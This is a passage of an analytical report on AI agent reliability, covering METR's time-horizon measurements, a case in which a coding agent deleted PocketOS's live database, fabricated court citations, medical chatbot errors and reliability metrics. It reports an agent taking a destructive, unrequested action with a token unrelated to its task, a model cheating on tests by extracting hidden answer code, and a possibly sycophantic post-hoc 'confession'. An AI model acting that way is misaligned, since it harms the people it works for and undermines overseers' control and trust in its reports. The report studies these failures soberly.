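| Constant failure rate | *T* | 0.32*T* | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as first published | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR reported it in March 2026 | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

In METR's first published values, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The gain was therefore much smaller for anyone who needed an agent to succeed four times in five.

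Part of the gap between the two horizons may come from the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that can flatten a fitted curve and so push the horizons further apart. The revised values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are closer together than the old ones, and those for Opus 4.5 predate the correction. The 80% horizon also falls in a range where, according to Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, task length barely affects difficulty, so a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way.

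### Safer with time, or a mixture of tasks

If the gap is real, one explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate stays constant during a task if the shape parameter *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The value of *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton compares the problem to the puzzle of why large, long-lived animals don't get far more cancer than small ones. The larger animals' bodies probably correct errors better, and agents may need something similar for long tasks.

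This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concludes that agents do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted and worse on short ones. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because its estimated *k* was similar to other agents'. A *k* of 0.6 would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is still well above 27 minutes but closer to it than his first prediction.

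The other explanation is that some tasks are much harder for agents than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its failure rate is constant within each task, yet its overall 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, about a quarter as long. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy ones, and the failure rate appears to fall.

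Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule it out, however precisely METR measures them. Such a curve can even come from agents whose failure rate rises during every task.

Running the same task repeatedly helps show whether an agent's failures are random or concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of some length will succeed twice in a row on 25% of them if they are all equally hard for it, and on 50% if it always solves half of them and never solves the others. Real agents fall in between. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs,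 the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Zhao uses these repeated runs to test how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice without failing should be as hard as doing a two-hour task once. If the two-hour task is harder, the failure rate must be rising, assuming a long task is like a short one that continues.

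None of the tests that Zhao counts as formal evidence showed a falling failure rate. For the five leading models on METR's original suite, the tests indicated a rising rate. On the larger suite, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with actual human timings. The paper is a preprint and relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. It supports the claim that nobody has shown failure rates to fall more strongly than the claim that they rise.

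The mixture of tasks may be the more useful explanation for a user. It implies that an agent that fails a task will often fail it again on a retry, and that a few trial runs on the user's own tasks may be more informative than a published horizon.

Predictions of how long a task agents can complete at very high success rates are unreliable. Two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Ord calls this horizon deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

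### The latest values, and what counts as success

The last model METR added to the chart based on its 228 tasks was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. METR warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

In tests that began in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR adds that a test's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

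The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at some long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if METR drops those runs. The tasks are within the agent's 50% horizon under the first and third rules but beyond it under the second. Only the second rule is right for someone who wants working software, because code that merely passes the tests is no use to them.

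In November 2026, METR published a new version of the chart after adding much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) relays a report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

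The models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Agents look much less capable in data from real work than a time horizon of a week suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help.

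| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. If the chance of failure is constant over time, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so 46% should become 21%. The actual rate was 35%, which fits a mixture of easy and hard tasks better, though researchers may also have chosen which long tasks to hand over.

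In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. This is a strong objection to using METR's time horizons to predict how well agents will do office work. METR also warns against this, because its tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. But OpenAI's figures at least doubled in seven months, so the two sources differ more on how reliable agents are than on whether their reliability is improving.

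### The PocketOS deletion

A time horizon counts all failures equally, whether the agent leaves a small bug or destroys a company's records. For example, Cursor, an AI programming tool, was running as an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

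The two main accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, the cloud company that stored the data. Each had reasons to blame the other, and neither published a full log of the agent's actions.

Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys or passwords that let programs connect to each other. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.

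To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets software control an account. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage.

The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so Crane could use neither. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

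In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume through Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately and offered no undo. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The accounts differ on other points.

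| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every token had full access, and customers couldn't limit it | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | The deletion destroyed them along with the volume | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also kept offsite copies for disasters |
| Recovery | Still uncertain after more than 30 hours | Railway later recovered all the data |

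Crane wrote before the recovery, so early coverage such as The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported lasting gaps in the data. A copy must have survived somewhere, although Abdelwahab doesn't say which one Railway used. Crane was still right about what he could restore himself that weekend. Both accounts agree on the most important point about the token, that it gave far more access than the job required and nothing had made this clear to Crane.

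Railway already knew that volumes deleted through its API could not be restored. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that API deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that these deletions, too, could be undone for 48 hours.

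An ordinary script with the same token could have done the same damage, but only if somebody had written the deletion into it. According to both accounts, nobody had asked for a deletion here. The agent contributed to the failure by choosing a deletion as a repair and using a token unrelated to its task. The failure had little to do with errors compounding over hundreds of steps, because a single request did all the damage. The agent couldn't reverse that request, so skill at repairing its own mistakes would not have helped.

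In other incidents in 2026, agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. These incidents belong mainly to the study of security and loss of control.

### Why the "confession" explains little

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a text that he calls a confession and treats as the agent "on the record". According to the text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. The text also quoted a rule against destructive commands from the agent's instructions.

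The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting what fits the conversation so far. When the agent wrote its explanation, the conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a question from an unhappy customer. An apology that lists the broken rules fits that conversation well, whether or not a guess about staging contributed to the original choice. Sycophancy may also have influenced the explanation, since Crane clearly thought the agent was at fault.

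The quoted rule prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, so it doesn't quite fit the case either. The agent's text extends the rule to databases on the grounds that deleting one is even worse. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the agent had applied the rule to databases beforehand and then ignored it.

A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation, but no log can show that it "guessed". To find the cause, an investigator could recreate the situation with dummy data and run it many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule or the presence of the token. Neither Crane nor Railway reports doing so.

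The confession also omits the causes that were easiest to fix, the token's wide access and the lack of an undo. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione, the head of the security company Keeper Security, calls the agent's explanation revealing. But he diagnoses a failure of access control, and the facts about the token support that diagnosis without the confession.

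### Errors that pass between agents

Some products divide a task among several agents. One might plan the work, others carry it out, and another check it. Each agent takes the others' output as input, including any mistakes.

Suppose one agent finds a sales figure and notes that it may be out of date. A second agent uses the figure in a summary but leaves out the warning. A third approves the summary after checking that its figure matches the one in the notes. Although the first agent was properly cautious, the user receives a possibly outdated figure that appears to have been confirmed, with no warning.

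A shared plan can make many agents fail together. If four agents work independently and each is wrong 5% of the time, all four will be wrong about 6 times in a million. If they all follow one planner that is wrong 5% of the time, they will all be wrong at least 50,000 times in a million. An agent added to check the work helps less than it seems to if it runs on the same model, since models often share errors.

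Agents can also fail together even when each one acts correctly on its own. If two stock-keeping agents both detect that a shop is ten tyres short and each orders ten, the shop ends up with ten too many.

There is little evidence from real use about how agents fail when they work together. METR's original tasks, as Ord points out, involved no interaction with other agents, so its time horizons don't measure how well teams of agents perform. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey of agent evaluation around five dimensions, none of which is specifically about agents working together. The PocketOS case involved a single agent. ITPro also mentions an incident at Meta in which data was exposed, but there an engineer, rather than another agent, followed an agent's bad advice.

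Evidence is lacking even though some people already run several agents at once. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. Many of those agents probably worked on separate tasks, where an error in one can't easily spread to another. The figures count agents but don't cover the messages between them, which are needed to tell whether one agent built on another's mistake.

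## How a failure becomes harm

Most wrong answers hurt nobody. If a hospital's AI assistant reports a normal lactate level that nobody measured, the nurse may notice, or a doctor may order a fresh test anyway. The patient is harmed only if the nurse can't tell that the figure is wrong, relies on it, and nobody who handles the case later catches the mistake.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 2% of the assistant's summaries contain a serious error. The nurse misses half of these errors and acts on 40% of the ones she misses, and a doctor later catches 90% of the resulting mistakes. The chance that a summary leads to harm is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 in 10,000. But an error that looks right to a nurse may well look right to a doctor too. If the doctor catches only half of the resulting mistakes, the chance of harm rises to 20 in 10,000, even though the assistant is just as accurate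 as before.

An agent can act on its output without a person first deciding whether to rely on it, as in the PocketOS deletion. Protection then has to come from limits on what the agent can do or from a way to undo its actions.

### Why people trust wrong answers

Over-reliance means acting on a system's output more than its reliability justifies, whether or not the output is correct. A lawyer who files ten citations without looking them up has relied on the product too much, even if all ten cases exist.

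One cause is automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues define as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Long before chatbots, people in aviation and in monitoring tasks overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. A nurse with a sepsis alarm could make either mistake, by assuming a patient is well because the alarm is silent or by treating a healthy patient because it went off.

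Bengio and colleagues also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This is a problem for most general-purpose products, because accepting a summary takes no work, while checking it means opening the record. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. This is presumably a correlation, since people already held these attitudes before the experiment, but it suggests that advertising could reduce checking by making people like the product.

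Exaggerated claims can also mislead people about what a product can do. Bengio warned in 2025 that misconceptions about the technology lead people to rely on it too much and to use it for tasks it can't perform. Such misconceptions may persist even after much use, because early experience with a system strongly affects how people treat it later. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot to tidy up letters will probably see it succeed many times before asking about a drug dose.

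Fluent wording makes this worse. People often judge what others know by how they talk, which usually works because someone who can discuss the details of a court case has probably read it. A language model can produce such details for a case that doesn't exist, without the hesitation or vagueness that might reveal that a person was guessing.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

A user who distrusts all of a product's output avoids its errors but loses its correct answers. Suppose a product answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its user, working alone, would answer 60% of any group of them correctly. She accepts 70% of the product's correct answers and half of its wrong ones, and uses her own judgment for the rest.

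| | Product right on 900 | Product right on 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she loses by rejecting good advice | 108 | 72 |
| Right answers she loses by accepting bad advice | 30 | 120 |
| Her total right answers | 822 | 648 |

When she uses the better product, rejecting good advice does her more than three times as much harm as accepting bad advice, but with the worse product, accepting bad advice does more harm. A general warning to be careful would therefore help users of the worse product but could hurt users of the better one. The problem is harder with a general-purpose product because it may be the better product for one question and the worse one for the next.

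### Invented cases in court

The first well-known case of fabricated citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, two lawyers with only limited access to a legal research service used ChatGPT to oppose a motion to dismiss the claim. Their filing cited and quoted at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

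In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith, in part because they defended the citations instead of correcting them.

The last step in the chain worked in this case, but only after the filing had wasted other people's time. Courts are unusual in that the opposing side has a strong reason to look for faults in a lawyer's filings, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. When someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, there is no opposing side with a reason to look for faults in the answer.

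Wide publicity for the case did not stop others from repeating the mistake. A July 2025 news report that Charlotin links to put the number of cases in the database at 160. By 17 May 2026 the database had 1,455 cases. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, it had 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. Of the US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves. Another 587 involved a lawyer, including 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far.

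These figures count court decisions, and some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder for invented citations. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed, so the database can't give an error rate. Not every entry records a punishment. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of more than one dollar. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, but these sums include both penalties and legal fee awards. In June 2026, a federal appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

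The client can lose far more than the lawyer. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts a trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. He filed two more documents with false citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a ruling on the merits. In October, the judge awarded another lawyer in the case $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

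Even three rounds of review can miss an invented case if the reviewing model reads only the brief, because it may judge the case by whether it sounds right, as the first model did. Trying to read the cases would have exposed the problem at once. The judge held that even if the filer's explanation was true, he would have broken the rules by filing cases without reading them.

Buying a specialist product doesn't remove the need to check either. Most entries in the database don't identify the tool, but Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the entries involving US lawyers named one sold to the legal profession. In one such case, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

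Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because somebody has to read and understand the opinion to catch one. ChatGPT also made up police testimony in an appeal covered by The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

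### Medical answers and who judges them

Medical researchers often ask doctors to judge a model's answers without letting any patient act on them. Bengio and colleagues write that models in one such study gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, but this doesn't match the study's main results. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of two Google research models, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, both built on a language model from 2022. Doctors rated 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers as potentially harmful. The figure nearest to 19% is 18.7%, the share of Med-PaLM's answers with incorrect or inappropriate content.

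| Answers written by | Incorrect or inappropriate content | Important information missing | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 16.1% | 47.6% | 29.7% |
| Med-PaLM | 18.7% | 15.3% | 5.9% |
| Clinicians | 1.4% | 11.1% | 5.7% |

Med-PaLM made slightly more errors of content than Flan-PaLM, but doctors judged about a fifth as many of its answers to be potentially harmful. It left out important information much less often, which Singhal and colleagues suggest is because it wrote longer answers. A count of false statements can therefore be a poor guide to harm. Doctors also rated one in 18 answers written by other doctors as potentially harmful.

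The ratings are rough. The test used 140 questions from the public, and only one clinician rated each answer, without knowing who had written it. With so few questions, 5.9% and 5.7% both amount to about eight answers. The raters also had to assume that somebody would act on the advice, so the results don't measure whether a patient would have noticed the error or asked a pharmacist.

Tests of newer models still find dangerous answers. The 2025 paper *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* covers 888 answers that publicly available chatbots gave to 222 questions from patients. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a method for judging medical answers, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13% across versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.

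*No-Harm-Jury* also summarises NOHARM, a larger test of 20 language models and four medical tools that look up information. NOHARM uses 1,100 tasks based on cases that primary care doctors refer to specialists. The systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, though this maximum doesn't describe a typical system. The percentages from these studies aren't comparable because the questions and definitions of harm differ.

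More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. An omission is especially hard for a user to catch, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Even a patient who looks up every drug the chatbot recommends may not learn that it left out an urgent test she needs.

### When people use the chatbot themselves

A randomised trial led by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when people have to describe a problem to a chatbot and act on its reply. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 online participants read medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. A control group did the same using whatever methods they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

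The chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all released in April or May 2024. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that people using the same models identified the conditions about a third of the time and chose the right course of action in around 45% of cases. The people using the models did no better than the control group.

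The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes in the study seemed to result from users leaving out important information. One participant mentioned severe stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Two others described the same dangerous headache. The one who wrote that it came on suddenly and was the worst ever was told to go to an emergency room, while the other was told to rest in a dark room.

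The users were only partly to blame. The chatbots should have asked for missing details, as a doctor asks a patient with stomach pain where it hurts. Their replies also often mixed good recommendations with bad ones, so some participants probably received the right advice and did not follow it. Warning these participants to trust chatbots less would not have helped, because their mistake was under-use. Even with the full scenario, the models had trouble telling urgent cases from less urgent ones, so the 94.9% doesn't mean that they would have given good advice about what to do.

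Participants were not ill, and people may describe their own pain differently from pain they have read about. In a New York Times article republished by The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had phased out the model in the study, and that current models make fewer mistakes and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Newer products may well do better, since asking more questions addresses one of the main causes of failure. But these figures are OpenAI's own, and a higher score for the model alone would not show that people do better when using it, because the earlier model's 94.9% was a poor guide to how its users did.

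### Code that passes review

Software usually goes through more checks than medical advice does. A programmer reads the code, automated tests run it, and a colleague may review it before customers get it. Bengio and colleagues still write that AI-generated code "often includes bugs" and that these bugs can make programs less secure. Their source for the bugs is a 2024 study of models translating programs between programming languages, which is weak evidence about how well current products write new code.

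More recent cases, such as Anthropic's word-selection bug of 2025, show that errors get past checks, but they don't show how often this happens. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a warning to any team that accepts code because it passes tests.

When the same model writes both the code and its tests, the tests can miss a mistake even if the model isn't cheating. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders over £100. The model misreads this as £100 or more, writes code that discounts an order of exactly £100, and then writes a test that expects the discount. The test passes because it repeats the misreading. A colleague who reads the code and the test will find that they agree, and can discover the mistake only by checking the shop's original request.

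Speed can also weaken review, even if the model makes no more errors per change than a person. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 5% of them flawed, and its reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. One flaw a month reaches customers. If an AI product lets the team make 300 changes a month, still with 5% flawed, and the hurried reviewers catch only 60% of the flaws, six reach customers. The team may still be better off if the extra changes are valuable enough, but it couldn't detect the increase from its error rate per change, which is still 5%.

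Harm can come long after the failure. A mistaken answer about a headache affects the person that evening, while code that mishandles 29 February may work for years before it charges thousands of people the wrong amount.

### Small failure rates and large numbers

Suppose a product fails in 0.1% of uses. Over 100 million uses, it fails 100,000 times. If users miss half of those failures and act on a fifth of the ones they miss, and later checks catch 90% of the resulting mistakes, the product still harms 1,000 people. Such totals are easy to reach, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

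A large number of failures doesn't show that the product is worse than a person. A doctor who answers 5,000 questions a year and fails at the same rate makes five mistakes a year. Answering 100 million questions would take 20,000 such doctors, and together they would also make 100,000 mistakes.

A general-purpose AI product's failures cluster more than doctors' mistakes do. Doctors train in different places and have different gaps in their knowledge, so a patient who doubts one can ask another. If the product is wrong about a drug interaction, it may give the same advice to everyone who asks, and a second product may repeat it. A faulty update can also harm many people before anyone connects the cases. However, the developer may be able to fix the error for everyone at once, while retraining 20,000 doctors would take much longer.

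### What users would otherwise have done

It is better to compare a product with what its users would have done without it than with perfection. The product's effect is only the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, whereas a comparison with perfection also counts failures that would have happened anyway.

The right baseline for a medical chatbot depends on what the user would have done without it. For a patient who would have seen a doctor, the clinicians in the study by Singhal and colleagues are a reasonable baseline. For one who would have searched the internet, the control group in the Oxford trial is a better one. Participants with chatbots in that trial did far worse than the 94.9% the models scored on their own, but comparing them with the control group shows only that the chatbots gave them no benefit, which is disappointing but much less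 alarming. Whatever the average shows, someone who would have called an ambulance but instead follows a chatbot's advice to rest is worse off.

Courts don't automatically excuse human error either. The lawyer in the *Flycatcher* case could have read the 60 cases and filed a brief with few or no invented ones. Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer, and a chatbot may help them write a clearer filing than they could alone. But a plain filing with no citations would be safer than one with fabricated cases. Charlotin lists a June 2023 filing, in a case against the mortgage company Fannie Mae, in which a self-represented plaintiff cited two fabricated cases. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay legal fees and costs.

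Using an AI product may also weaken the skills of the people it is compared with. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began working with it. This is only one study, but if the effect is real, a hospital that compares the product with its doctors after a year may rate the product higher partly because the doctors have become worse. Comparing the product with doctors who had never used it would avoid this problem. The doctors who do use it would also be less able to catch its mistakes.

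Even a fair comparison of averages can hide people whom the product has harmed. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 40 would get the right answer by searching the internet and 40 by asking a chatbot, but only 25 would get it both ways. The chatbot then helps 15 people and misleads 15 others who would have been right without it. A trial like Oxford's, which gives each method to a different group, would show no difference between the methods.

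## Measuring reliability

Suppose a company tests two agents on the same set of customer requests. Agent A always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest, while agent B succeeds half the time on every request. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but agent A is much more useful. After a few runs, the company will know which requests agent A can handle and can send the others to staff. It can't do this with agent B, which may fail on any request.

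To tell the two apart, the company has to run each task several times. If *p* is an agent's chance of succeeding at a task, its outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time. Another measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed, which is the average of *pᵏ* over all tasks. It differs from pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

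| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |

Agent B scores almost perfectly on pass@8 but very poorly on pass^8, and which measure is right depends on how the agent is used. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can reliably recognise correct code, because they can let the agent try eight times and keep a version that works. If a company uses the agent to answer the same question from eight customers, all eight answers need to be right, so pass^8 is the better measure.

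### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and their co-authors developed a broader set of measures. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability here means whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety means only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm this could do.

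| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
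| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close each stated confidence is to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
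| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when there are any |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each robustness metric is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75 on prompt robustness.

Two agents that each succeed on 70% of tasks can illustrate the predictability metrics. One always reports 70% confidence, while the other reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed.

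To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. They then subtract the weighted average of these gaps from 1. Discrimination is the same AUC used for the sepsis model, but here it compares stated confidence on successes with stated confidence on failures, counting ties as half. The Brier metric is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

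| | Always 70% | 95% on successes, 30% on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier metric | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a company decide which results to check. The second is less well calibrated, yet a company could catch every failure by checking all results with confidence below 50%. The second agent gets a better Brier score because the metric reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures.

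The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The predictability score uses only the Brier metric. The two measures of an agent's actions count as one so that they don't dominate the consistency score.

### Why the overall score leaves out safety

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

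where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Compliance matters even when nothing bad happens. For example, an airline's agent might skip an identity check because a caller volunteers a booking number. If the caller really is the customer, nobody suffers, but a stranger who guessed the number could get through in the same way.

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that deletes a customer's records in 1% of tasks, and otherwise follows every rule, has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, these deletions would lower it by only 0.0025, which a slight gain in consistency could offset. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate condition agents must meet.

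This solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. A buyer needs the number of serious violations as well as the score.

### How 15 models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent provides customer service to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

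Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it. The robustness tests used five rewordings of each task by GPT-4o, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed data formats and tool names. After finishing a task, each agent was asked how confident it was. GPT-4o also read the logs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and even the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

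Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. Rewording the prompts caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA. The researchers suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because only a few sequences of actions are valid there, while an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may run an entirely different web search.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best, but all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was about as good as chance at separating correct results from incorrect ones. This is a problem for a company that wants staff to check only the doubtful cases, because it needs discrimination more than calibration.

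The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all models, and serious violations were rare. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both.

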